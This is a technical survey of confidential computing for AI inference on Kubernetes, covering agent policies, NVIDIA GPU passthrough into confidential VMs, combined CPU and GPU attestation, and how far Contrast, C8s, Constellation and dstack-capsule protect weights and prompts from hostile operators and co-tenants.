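A strict policy makes routine updates harder. Johnson and colleagues note that a security update to a container image changes the policy, so the owner also has to change the rules for releasing keys. Changing a command-line argument has the same effect. If the owner forgets to update the policy, the agent refuses to create the container. Trustee's reference values need updating too.

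Small mistakes in a policy can also be hard to diagnose. A bug report to Red Hat describes pods that never finished starting because the sample policy in the documentation lacked three import lines.

In *Measurement and Attestation Schemes for Container Sandboxes*, Magnus Kulke, a speaker at the open-source conference FOSDEM, attributes part of the difficulty to the way Kubernetes changes pods while they run. Some of the factors involved are hard to predict. Kulke describes policies in the slides as a viable mitigation but "maybe not fully adequate".

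Policies are also hard for outsiders to check. Before the file-copying fix, genpolicy's rules already ran to more than 1,500 lines. A customer of an inference service receives only a hash of the policy in the attestation report, so the service has to publish the policy itself and someone has to read it.

Edgeless Systems warns that anyone who can list the cluster's pods can read the policy's text, including any passwords that the tool copied into it from environment variables. Sealed secrets should avoid this problem.

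The most obvious inconvenience of a strict policy is that developers can't debug a failing pod in the usual ways, by reading its logs or opening a shell. Allowing either one for developers also allows it for the host.

The OpenShift tutorial allows two exact commands for a particular pod and adds the new policy's hash to Trustee's reference values. One command prints the kernel version, which is harmless. The other fetches an example secret from Trustee and displays it to whoever runs the command. That is fine for a demonstration, but in production it would give the secret to the cluster's administrators.

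Red Hat has planned a restrictive default that blocks exec and logs, with instructions for overriding it on a single pod. This default is better, but overriding it on a production pod would let administrators read whatever the server logs, which may include prompts.

A safer way to investigate most failures is to run a second copy of the server with a permissive policy, public weights and invented prompts. Trustee can withhold the production keys from this copy. For problems that appear only in production, the server could send its logs over an encrypted connection to a machine the owner controls.

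## How do GPUs and their drivers get into a confidential pod?

The host controls the physical GPU, so a pod must get its GPU from a machine it doesn't trust. The host detaches the GPU from its own software and attaches it to the pod's VM. Software in the VM then loads the driver, collects evidence that the GPU is genuine and in confidential mode, and encrypts the data it sends over the PCI Express bus, which connects the GPU to the rest of the machine.

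NVIDIA's Confidential Containers Reference Architecture is a tested set of components for getting GPUs and their drivers into confidential pods on Kubernetes. It combines Kata and Confidential Containers with NVIDIA's own software. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe version 1.0, from May 2026, as the first generally available release.

### From the host to the container

The GPU Operator, which manages GPUs across a Kubernetes cluster, installs three helper programs on each machine: the VFIO Manager, the Confidential Computing Manager and the sandbox device plugin. The Kata Containers guide to GPU workloads describes the rest of the process.

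1. The VFIO Manager assigns the GPUs to vfio-pci, a generic Linux driver that lets a VM control a physical device directly. This is called passthrough. The host can't have NVIDIA's own driver installed, because it would interfere.
2. The Confidential Computing Manager switches the GPUs to confidential mode and resets them.
3. The sandbox device plugin tells Kubernetes how many GPUs the machine has.
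4. A user submits a pod that requests a GPU and a confidential runtime class. The plugin reserves a GPU, and the Kata runtime asks the kubelet which one.
5. Kata starts the VM with the GPU already attached. NVIDIA's design doesn't support adding one later.
6. In the guest, the kernel starts NVRC (NVIDIA Runtime Container), a small program that takes the place of Linux's usual startup system. NVRC finds the GPU, loads the driver, lists the device files and libraries that containers will need, and starts the guest agent.
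7. The driver and the GPU agree on a secret and derive their encryption keys from it.
8. When the pod first needs a secret from Trustee, the attestation agent sends evidence about both the processor and the GPU. It also marks the GPU as ready for work.
9. The guest agent creates the container and adds the files on NVRC's list. PyTorch then finds the GPU as it would on an ordinary server.

A kernel option can make NVRC mark the GPU as ready without attestation. Kata uses it for a simple test program that needs no secrets. A production pod shouldn't use it, and a verifier that checks the kernel's command line can detect the option.

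### Which components the owner has to trust

| Component | Location | Does the pod's owner have to trust it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU Operator | Cluster, outside the TEE | No |
| VFIO Manager | Host | No |
| Confidential Computing Manager | Host | No, if the owner checks the GPU's mode |
| Sandbox device plugin | Host | No |
| NVRC | Guest | Yes |
| NVIDIA's driver and libraries | Guest | Yes |
| The GPU and its firmware | GPU | Yes |

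A hostile host could replace any of its own components. It could then withhold the GPU, which it can do even without replacing anything, or attach one in the wrong mode, which attestation should reveal.

The driver is a much larger concern. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025) examines confidential computing on NVIDIA's H100. The driver in the guest's kernel negotiates the master secret that protects all traffic with the GPU, so an attacker who takes over that kernel can read everything the pod sends to the GPU. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, but the CUDA libraries that programs use to control the GPU are closed, as is most of the GPU's firmware. Gu and colleagues therefore had to infer how the system behaves from intercepted messages and NVIDIA's patents.

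Some of the GPU's firmware ships with the driver, which loads it into memory the host can alter. The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware before running it, so the host can't substitute its own version.

To limit the other software in the guest, Kata's developers build the driver in a full Ubuntu system and copy only the necessary files into a minimal image. The driver itself remains in that image, and updating it requires new reference values for attestation.

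### Encrypted data on the bus

The guest encrypts data for the GPU and places it in a staging buffer that the host can also read. The GPU copies the data and decrypts it in a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way. The encryption uses a counter that changes with every message, which prevents the host from replaying old ones.

Confidential mode also stops the host from reading the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues scanned an H100's registers from the host and found that 99.78 percent of the reads returned zero. However, 1,042 fields still returned values, and NVIDIA hasn't documented what all of them do.

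Gu and colleagues also found weaknesses in the messages between the driver and the GPU's control processor. The contents are encrypted, but most of the metadata is not, and the host can alter it to repeat, reorder or drop commands. A transfer's duration can also reveal its approximate size. Neither problem directly exposes weights or prompts. However, the researchers couldn't assess the path that CUDA programs use, because the software is closed-source. PyTorch and vLLM depend on that path, so the lack of an independent assessment is a significant gap.

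### Why the verifier has to check both chips

The GPU signs its attestation report with a key derived from a secret built into the chip. The verifier follows the certificates up to NVIDIA, checks that none has been revoked, and compares the firmware's measurements with values that NVIDIA publishes.

If a verifier checks only the processor, it may not detect that the host has attached a GPU with confidential mode turned off, even when the guest is running the right software. The host can then read the weights in that GPU's memory.

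If the verifier checked only the GPU, the host could attach a genuine GPU in the right mode to an ordinary VM and read the weights and prompts in the VM's memory before the driver encrypted them. Intel recommends combined attestation for a similar reason, since the GPU depends on the processor's TEE to manage the secure channel between them.

The verifier needs valid reports from both the GPU and the pod's VM, as well as evidence that the GPU is connected to that VM. Otherwise, an attacker could present the VM's report alongside one from a genuine GPU in another machine.

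*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA employees, proposes a common format for the combined result on Microsoft's Azure. Under the proposal, the owner should release secrets only if every component passes and the verifier has established that the components belong together. The field that reports this connection is optional and can be "unknown", so an owner should require it to be "true".

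The draft also assumes that the set of GPUs never changes after launch and that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink. A model split across several GPUs normally needs those links, so the draft's trust model doesn't yet suit this setup.

An overall pass can also hide problems. In the draft's sample result, the overall status is "affirming" even though the Intel platform is marked "OutOfDate" and has two security advisories. Owners should write rules for the individual results as well as the overall one.

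### Limits of version 1.0

NVIDIA lists several restrictions. Some result from the hardware, and others from the software that NVIDIA has built and tested.

| Restriction | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every GPU on the host must be in confidential mode | NVIDIA doesn't support mixed machines, and its tools set the mode for a whole node |
| A pod with several GPUs must take all of them | On H100 and H200 systems, one VM needs exclusive use of the switches between GPUs |
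| Only containerd works as the container manager | NVIDIA supports no other, although Kata also works with CRI-O |
| Kata can't run inside another VM | Kata creates its own VMs and needs direct access to the physical machine |
| Devices can't transfer data directly to each other over PCI | The Linux interface used for passthrough, IOMMUFD, can't yet map the devices' memory regions |

NVIDIA's H100 and H200 (Hopper) GPUs exchange data over NVLink without encryption. Giving one VM all the GPUs and switches prevents other VMs from accessing that traffic. The newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, so the owner no longer has to trust the switches. Version 1.0 still requires a multi-GPU pod on Blackwell to be assigned every GPU, which suggests that the remaining limit is in the software.

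A pod on an eight-GPU server can therefore have one GPU or eight, but not two or four. This can waste GPU capacity. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* found that a model with 229 billion parameters ran on four B200 GPUs at 94 percent of its speed on eight. An owner could reduce the waste by running two copies of the model in the same pod.

NVIDIA's documents are inconsistent about whether the all-GPUs rule applies to pods with a single GPU. The architecture overview applies it only to multi-GPU pods, while *Supported Platforms* words it as if it covered single-GPU pods too. Kata's guide describes one GPU per pod as a normal mode, so the overview is probably right, but an operator who plans to run eight single-GPU pods on a server should confirm this with NVIDIA.

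GPUs can still communicate over NVLink despite the ban on direct PCI transfers. Confidential mode also blocks GPUDirect RDMA, which normally lets a network card read a GPU's memory directly, so data for a GPU on another machine has to pass through both machines' processors. This makes it harder to spread a model over several servers.

A new standard called TDISP should eventually let a GPU access the guest's private memory directly over an encrypted bus, without staging buffers. The B200 system in the benchmark didn't support it in June 2026.

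### Sharing one GPU

Confidential pods in separate VMs can't share a GPU. Passthrough gives the whole device to one VM, and that VM's driver establishes the master secret for all of the GPU's traffic. NVIDIA has two methods for dividing a GPU among VMs, MIG and vGPU, but its *Reference Implementations* says neither works in confidential mode. Safe sharing would require separate keys, memory protection and attestation for each VM's part of the GPU.

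NVIDIA may once have planned to let several tenants share a GPU in confidential computing mode. According to *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU*, a question on NVIDIA's developer forum, the company's first white paper on the subject mentioned this, but a later one seems to have dropped the idea.

Pods can share a GPU when they run in the same confidential VM, as they do on a confidential node in Asad and colleagues' C8s design. The node has one driver and one secure connection to the GPU, and programs can take turns using the GPU as they would on an ordinary server. The node's attestation report includes the GPU's evidence.

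The drawback is that only the shared kernel and driver isolate the pods from each other. Gu and colleagues cite several attacks on GPUs, including leaks through the cache, that typically require the attacker and victim to share a device. Sharing is reasonable when the pods belong to one owner but risky when they belong to competitors.

*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* (2026) describes a system that gives each pod its own attestation, so users can verify the particular pod they are using. The pods still share a TDX VM.

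### What an unmodified PyTorch or vLLM image needs

Existing CUDA programs run on a confidential GPU without code changes, as Chrapek and colleagues note, but the container image and its configuration still have to meet several conditions.

- **Matching versions.** The guest image supplies the driver, while the container supplies PyTorch and the CUDA runtime. The driver has to be new enough for that CUDA version. Because the driver is part of the attested guest image, a pod's owner can't simply upgrade it from the container.
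- **A standard C library.** Kata's guide rules out images based on musl, the small C library in Alpine Linux, as well as "distroless" images, which omit most of the usual system files. It recommends starting from one of NVIDIA's CUDA images.
- **Longer timeouts.** The kubelet normally waits two minutes for a container to start. A 20-gigabyte image takes 160 seconds to download over a 1-gigabit connection, even before unpacking. NVIDIA's *Deploy Confidential Containers* recommends a limit of 20 minutes for large images. Anything longer also requires changes to the timeouts in Kata's shim and guest agent.
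- **Storage for weights.** Large weights belong on a separate encrypted disk, not in the image. They cross the encrypted bus at about 10 gigabytes per second, so 140 gigabytes would take at least 14 seconds to reach a single GPU.

A working image may still be slow. In the Blackwell benchmark by the vendor Confidential.ai, unmodified vLLM lost about half its speed when it processed eight requests at once.

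Confidential mode slows token generation partly because the server must wait for each new token to be copied back from the GPU. Normally, it prepares the next step during the copy. Moving the copy to a separate thread avoids the wait. Each command to the GPU also takes about 16 microseconds in confidential mode, instead of 3.5. In a test with about 181 commands per token step, confidential mode made the step 2.4 times as long. Recording the commands as a "CUDA graph", which the program submits all at once, reduced the slowdown to 4 percent.

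With both changes, a single GPU lost less than 1 percent of its speed on SGLang, another inference server. In June 2026, the standard releases of the inference servers didn't yet include the separate copying thread, so a team can check its version before attributing a slowdown to the hardware. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13 percent slower in the better configurations because the traffic between GPUs is encrypted, and neither change helps with that.

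Confidential mode also disables detailed GPU profiling and some timers, because they could leak information about protected data. Software that uses those timers to find the fastest version of an operation may pick a slower one.

### Red Hat's implementation

In May 2026, Red Hat described its own version for OpenShift. It uses the same GPU Operator and host components as NVIDIA's architecture. It adds a runtime class called "kata-cc-nvidia-gpu" and puts the driver in the guest's initial RAM disk.

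When a pod requests a secret, Trustee checks the processor's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. By default, Trustee releases the secret only if both results are affirming. The default GPU policy contains no reference values, so the owner relies on NVIDIA's service for the entire GPU check. The owner already has to trust NVIDIA's hardware, but relying on the service also makes new pods depend on its availability.

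In Red Hat's example result, the processor's status is "affirming", but its file system score is 0, outside the affirming range of 2 to 31. The pass therefore provides no assurance about the file system.

Red Hat's version was more limited than NVIDIA's. A confidential pod could have only one GPU, and a cluster could use AMD's or Intel's confidential VMs but not both. Red Hat had tested the H100 and the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. GPU support was still a preview in version 1.12 of Red Hat's software.

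### Changes after version 1.0

A draft of NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.1 adds the B300 GPU, Ubuntu 26.04 as a host system, and newer versions of Kata and containerd. It doesn't mention lifting any of the restrictions in version 1.0.

The Kata version determines which security flaws are fixed. NVIDIA validated version 1.0 with Kata 3.29, which fixes the file-copying flaw. The 1.1 draft uses Kata 3.31.0, which also fixes the annotation flaw that exposed the host's files. Neither Kata version has the later fix for how policies check mounts. Operators should ask NVIDIA whether it has added the missing fixes to the versions it supports.

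Cost may also affect the choice. NVIDIA allows free use of its confidential computing features for research and trials but requires a paid license for production.

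## How much must the operator of the Kubernetes cluster be trusted?

The owner of a well-configured confidential pod doesn't have to trust the cluster's operator with the pod's memory or program code, but still depends on the operator to keep the pod running. A hostile operator can also do harm through anything the pod accepts without checking, such as settings, storage and network addresses. In tests by Liu and colleagues, weaknesses in the orchestrator's components often undermined the protection even though the hardware's isolation stayed intact.

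### What a hostile control plane can still do

The table assumes that the pod has a strict agent policy and that a verifier checks the policy's hash.

| Action | Possible harm | Would attestation reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the image or start command | The pod runs the attacker's code | Yes. The policy blocks the change, and a weaker policy has a different hash |
| Leave out an environment variable | A protective setting returns to its default | No |
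| Edit a mounted settings file | The program runs with the attacker's settings | No |
| Substitute a storage volume | The program reads false data or writes secrets where the host can read them | No |
| Redirect network traffic | The program connects to an impostor | No, but checking certificates prevents it |
| Read the pod's specification | The operator learns the settings and any passwords in them | No |
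| Start extra copies of a pod | Two databases both act as leader | No, because each copy is genuine |
| Put an attacker's pod on the same machine | Data leaks through side channels | No |
| Restore an old policy or old data | A fixed flaw returns | Only an old policy, if the verifier has stopped accepting its hash |
| Refuse to run the pod | The service stops | No, but users notice |

Kubernetes stores settings in objects called ConfigMaps, which a pod can read as environment variables or files. The control plane can edit them at any time. Contrast's policy tool can take a ConfigMap into account if it is available when the owner generates the policy, but the policy doesn't check the contents of mounted files. Edgeless Systems' *Hardening*, a guide for Contrast users, advises that applications inspect such files carefully before using them. NVIDIA also treats environment variables and ConfigMaps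 as untrusted unless Trustee supplies them as sealed secrets. For an inference server, it is simpler to put fixed settings in the container image, whose hash the policy checks.

The untrusted host also configures most of a Contrast pod's network, including how it looks up names, so a server that connects to a document database by name could reach an impostor. The host may also have altered the file that defines "localhost", the usual name for a program's own machine, so the guide recommends the numeric address 127.0.0.1 instead. For connections between pods, a program can guard against impostors by requiring a certificate that only an attested pod can obtain.

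Certificates don't prevent harm from extra copies of a pod. Contrast can't distinguish between pods with the same policy or limit how many of them receive certificates. This is fine for a group of identical inference servers, but it doesn't stop the attack on MySQL in which two pods both act as leader. A database needs a way to choose its leader that doesn't depend on a number from the control plane.

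Old data is difficult to handle because it was once correct. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* that earlier defenses against replay only let a program's state move forward. This also blocks legitimate rollbacks, which administrators need to recover from corruption or a bad configuration. Kubernetes teams often return to an earlier release for the same reason, so a verifier can't reject everything old. It should remove only the hashes of versions with known flaws.

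### A boundary around the whole cluster

Constellation runs the whole cluster in confidential VMs. It attests each node before the node joins, encrypts network traffic and storage, and gives the owner a single certificate for verifying the cluster. The control plane's database is also inside the confidential VMs, so the cloud provider can't read the pod specifications or edit the ConfigMaps stored there.

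Edgeless Systems' *Constellation is now open source* (2022) announced the open-source release of Constellation, but the company has since ended updates and support, according to a notice in the project's code repository, Edgeless Systems' *Constellation*. Version 2.24.0 came out in September 2025, and the last recorded changes date from that October. Any new deployment would need a plan for fixing security flaws in Constellation's Kubernetes and Linux components.

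In *Our strategic shift in confidential Kubernetes*, Eckert gives two main reasons for the decision. Most organizations prefer a managed Kubernetes service, but Constellation requires them to run and upgrade the control plane themselves. Constellation also protects only against the infrastructure provider. Anyone with administrative access to the cluster can reach every workload, and users can't attest individual workloads.

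Constellation therefore suits a company that trusts its own administrators and wants to move its servers to a cloud it doesn't trust. It doesn't suit an inference company that wants to prove to customers that its own staff can't read their prompts. Eckert also cites Germany's electronic health records, whose rules require that even the system's operator be unable to access patient data.

### A boundary around each node

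A managed cluster can run its worker nodes in confidential VMs while the provider still runs the control plane. In an undated product sheet, Edgeless Systems objects that the large managed services don't verify these nodes, so they protect only against direct access to a node's memory and similar physical attacks. The sheet advertises a competing product, but the objection is sound because an unattested node could be running altered software.

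A node boundary is useful only if someone attests the node before it receives secrets and the node can reject the control plane's instructions, as the image checker in C8s does.

### A boundary around each pod

Contrast leaves the control plane and the nodes untrusted and gives each pod its own confidential VM. The owner writes a manifest that lists the permitted initdata hashes and sends it to the Coordinator, an attestation service that runs in a confidential pod. Each new pod sends the Coordinator an attestation report. If the pod's hash is on the list, the Coordinator issues a certificate that the pod uses to encrypt traffic and identify itself to other pods. Users only have to verify the Coordinator and read its manifest to know which workloads can join.

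Contrast can run beside ordinary pods in an existing cluster, so a company can protect only the workloads that need it. However, according to Edgeless Systems' *Planned features and limitations*, Contrast requires physical machines with SEV-SNP or TDX, which limits the choice of public clouds.

Contrast's Coordinator creates a secret seed when it receives its first manifest. Edgeless Systems' *Secrets & recovery* explains that the Coordinator uses this seed to derive its root certificate key and the keys that workloads can use to encrypt stored data. The workload's owner receives an encrypted copy of the seed and can derive the same storage keys from it. Edgeless Systems' *Security overview* says that users don't necessarily have to trust the workload's owner, but they must trust whoever holds the seed if the service stores their data under these keys. If the cluster's operator holds it,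 the pod boundary doesn't protect that data from the operator.

The Coordinator also keeps its manifest history in ConfigMaps, as Edgeless Systems' *Recover Contrast Coordinator* describes. It signs the history so the control plane can't forge an entry, but a signature alone wouldn't reveal that the control plane had substituted an older, genuine copy. After a restart, the Coordinator waits for someone with the owner's key to restore it. The owner should then check that it reports the latest manifest.

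These safeguards have had flaws. One, reported in 2025, was that a Coordinator under recovery didn't check the seed it received. GitLab's *Contrast's unauthenticated recovery allows Coordinator impersonation* (2025) explains that an attacker could set up an impostor Coordinator with a valid manifest and a seed the attacker chose, then redirect an owner's connection to it. Version 1.4.1 fixed the flaw, according to the Go team's *Vulnerability Report* (2025).

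Another flaw shows that disk encryption doesn't always protect a guest's secrets from the host. Corgea's *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used* describes a malicious host that supplies a specially prepared disk that opens with any password. The guest then writes its secrets to the disk in plaintext or under a key that the attacker knows. The attack worked because nothing authenticated the disk's own description of its encryption.

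In August 2026, Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for github.com/edgelesssys/contrast in go* listed nine advisories for Contrast, five of them rated high. They include BadAML and the file-copying flaw. The software around the TEE therefore needs regular updates. The count isn't evidence that Contrast is less secure than its competitors, since a project that looks for flaws and publishes them will have more advisories.

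### How C8s gives a pod its identity

C8s supports both node and pod boundaries and uses pods by default. Asad and colleagues published the design in April 2026, and there is a public code repository. The central component, the Certificate Distribution Service (CDS), runs in confidential VMs and checks every other component's attestation. An inference server on an attested node gets its certificate as follows.

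1. The node starts as a confidential VM and sends its attestation report to the CDS. The CDS checks the hardware's signature, the measurement and the firmware version, then gives the node a credential.
2. The control plane assigns the inference server to the node. Before the container starts, the node's image checker confirms that the image is on the signed list.
3. The pod generates a new key pair. Its private key stays in encrypted memory.
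4. An attestation service on the node combines the node's hardware report with the image's hash, the pod's identity and the pod's public key, and signs the result.
5. The pod sends this evidence to the CDS, which checks it and issues a certificate for the pod's key.
6. A small setup container gives the certificate to a network proxy on the node and routes the pod's traffic through it. The server needs no changes.

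If the pod has its own confidential VM, its hardware report contains a hash of the pod's public key, so no service on the node has to confirm that the key belongs to the pod.

Certificates last for hours. To renew one, a pod has to pass attestation again, so a pod with an outdated or withdrawn measurement loses access when its certificate expires. If the CDS fails, existing pods keep working until their certificates expire, but new ones can't join. If every copy of the CDS stops, the signing key is lost and the operator has to set up the service again. A hostile control plane could stop every copy, but this would cause an outage, not a leak.

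The CDS also helps release the key that decrypts a model's weights. In the recommended method, the customer's own key server verifies the pod's attestation and encrypts the key so that only that pod can read it. The CDS only passes the encrypted key along. Customers whose key server can't do this can let the CDS briefly handle the key in plaintext, but a compromised CDS could then steal it.

Users connect through an entry point that runs in a confidential VM. Its attestation report includes a recent timestamp signed by the CDS, which stops an attacker from presenting an old report. The report also contains a hash of the connection's key, which Asad and colleagues consider enough to tie the report to the connection. Sardar's work on attested TLS suggests that this claim needs independent analysis.

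#### Where C8s still relies on the operator

Asad and colleagues conclude that a hostile control plane can only deny service. That conclusion is too strong for the node boundary, because the checker compares image hashes but not start commands, variables or mounts. An approved image with a different start command could expose data, particularly if it contains a general-purpose interpreter such as Python. Contrast avoids this by also checking the command.

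The design also lists operators as untrusted, yet an operator verifies the CDS at installation and signs the first list of permitted images. A dishonest operator could approve an image that leaks prompts. Users can ask the CDS for the list it is enforcing, but it shows only the current and previous versions, so a malicious entry would no longer be visible after two updates. Asad and colleagues plan to add a permanent log, which would be a considerable improvement.

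Asad and colleagues write that traffic is encrypted from pod to pod, but in their diagram and plans for future work, encryption ends at the node's proxy when the TEE encloses the node. The proxy is inside the TEE, so this doesn't expose traffic to the host, but an attacker who took over the node's kernel could read it.

The table compares the three boundaries. The node and pod columns give Asad and colleagues' estimates, because their paper includes no benchmarks. The cluster column relies on Eckert's description of Constellation.

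| | Whole cluster | Node | Pod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | From the cloud provider, but not from the cluster's administrators | From the hypervisor. Pods on a node share a kernel | From the hypervisor and from other pods |
| Start-up time | No figure given | Seconds, including the image download | An extra VM boot, or tens of seconds more if a cloud provider has to create the VM |
| Overhead | The owner runs the control plane | Low, because pods share a kernel and helper programs | A few hundred megabytes of memory per pod |
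| Tenancy | One organization that trusts itself | One tenant per node if tenants need strong isolation | Several tenants can share a node |

The node boundary is often more practical for a single company's inference servers, especially if its pods need to share GPUs. The pod boundary is better when customers distrust one another or the company that runs the cluster.

### Pod attestation on a shared node

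*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack* describes dstack-capsule, which attests individual pods in a shared TDX VM to avoid the overhead of a separate VM for each pod.

TDX's runtime registers are append-only and pods start and stop constantly, so a verifier would need the node's entire history to check one pod recorded there. The system therefore uses these registers only for the node's fixed software and puts each pod's identity in a 64-byte field that the processor signs in every attestation report.

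When a pod asks for a report, an agent on the node fills this field with a hash of four items: data from the user, the pod's unique number, a hash of its full specification and the name of its workload. The user calculates the same hash and compares the two. The user also checks the processor's signature, the operating system's measurements and the record of the node's startup.

The agent gets the requesting pod's identity from the node's kernel, so a pod can't simply claim to be another. In a test, a forged pod number had no effect. The specification's hash covers the image reference, command, environment variables and volumes, so it would reveal some changes that the C8s node checker misses. The hash probably doesn't cover the contents of a ConfigMap, because a specification normally refers to a ConfigMap by name.

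Storage and network components need special privileges while a node is being set up, but customers' pods shouldn't have them, so the agent triggers a "privilege fuse" after setup. From then on, the node rejects new privileged pods, even after a restart, and the register that records the agent stops changing. The developers started 20 pods afterward and confirmed that the register stayed the same.

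| Measurement | dstack-capsule | Confidential Containers |
|---|---|---|
| Average start-up time, with the image already downloaded | 6.25 seconds | 8.85 seconds |
| Memory for each additional idle pod | About 2 MB | About 2,075 MB |
| Idle pods with 64 GB of memory | 86 | About 30 |

The shared system uses 793 megabytes before any pod starts. It stopped at 86 pods because these and the 24 system pods reached Kubernetes' limit of 110. Producing an attestation report took about 24 milliseconds.

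The memory savings matter mainly for clusters with many small services. Most of the 2,075 megabytes may also come from the default memory size of a VM, since Asad and colleagues estimate a much lower overhead. The start-up test consisted of five runs with a tiny image. The developers didn't measure the effect of encrypting storage and network traffic, because their test setup would have produced misleading results.

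They also write that Confidential Containers can't prove which container is running, although an attested policy can close this gap. So dstack-capsule's advantage is combining pod-level evidence with low overhead. The tradeoff is that all pods on a node share a kernel, and a user has to trust that kernel and the agent to isolate the pods from each other.

### The case for separate machines

Zvonko Kaiser, an engineer at NVIDIA, argues that none of these boundaries is enough when tenants distrust one another. In *If it's shared, it's vulnerable* (Kaiser, 2026), he points out that attestation covers what runs inside a tenant's boundary but not what lies beneath it. Tenants on the same machine share caches, memory buses and other hardware, and tenants in the same cluster share a control plane. The operator owns both the hardware and the control plane, and no tenant's attestation report covers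 either.

The best example is an attack called TDXRay. TDX encrypts the contents of memory, but it doesn't hide which locations a program uses or when, and a language model's tokenizer reads different parts of memory for different words. According to Kaiser, another tenant on the same processor watched these accesses in the shared cache and reconstructed a prompt word for word, even though the TDX VM's encryption was working and its attestation was valid.

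Some attacks require the attacker to be on the same processor as the victim. A shared control plane makes these attacks easier because its scheduler decides which pods run on that processor. Kubernetes' designers also assumed that a cluster's users would cooperate. The control plane keeps all tenants' records in one database without separating them, and a stolen administrator's credential can expose them all.

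Kaiser counts 39 named attacks on shared layers since 2023, but none on two security chips, one from Apple and one from Google, that share no hardware with ordinary programs. Adding software between tenants wouldn't help, because it would run on the same hardware. Kaiser concludes that each tenant needs its own node and its own control plane.

This is a strong argument against putting competitors on one machine. A patch can fix a missing check in an agent policy, but a cloud provider can't easily remove a shared cache. Asad and colleagues partly agree and recommend one tenant per node for high-compliance deployments that use the node boundary.

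The count of 39 is weaker evidence than the TDXRay example. It includes BadAML, Heckler and WeSee, which the host carries out, so they work just as well on a node with one tenant. Other entries require physical access, and one concerns a different kind of processor. Separate nodes protect tenants from one another, but tenants must still trust the operator. A hostile operator still controls the hypervisor and could probably watch the cache from there, contrary to Kaiser's claim that only physical access remains as a threat once a tenant has its own node.

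Separate control planes have the same limit. They stop one tenant's stolen credential from exposing the other tenants, but a cloud provider that runs all the control planes can still edit every tenant's settings.

### What separation costs

Suppose ten customers each need one GPU and the provider's servers have eight GPUs each. If customers can share servers, the provider needs two servers, and 6 of the 16 GPUs are idle. If each customer needs a separate server, the provider needs ten, and 70 of the 80 GPUs are idle. Each customer's control plane would also need its own machines, upgrades and monitoring.

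Reserving a whole server for one confidential pod wastes much less capacity when the model is large. Under NVIDIA's current design, a confidential pod that needs several GPUs must take all the GPUs in its server, so little of the machine is left for other pods anyway.

C8s, Contrast and dstack-capsule are also designed to provide less protection than Kaiser demands, since all three exclude side channels and denial of service from their threat models. They aim to stop an operator from reading memory directly or changing a pod's software, and TDXRay doesn't show that they fail at this. They also reduce what a shared control plane can reveal, because an attested pod can get its secrets from a key service instead of the cluster's database. The control plane can still reveal pod specifications, timing and which workloads run together.

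A product's threat model can reasonably exclude side channels, but that does not protect users whose prompts leak through the cache. Companies that handle medical or legal prompts should ask for a dedicated machine as well as a confidential pod. For less sensitive work, sharing a machine is a reasonable way to save money if each tenant has its own confidential VM.
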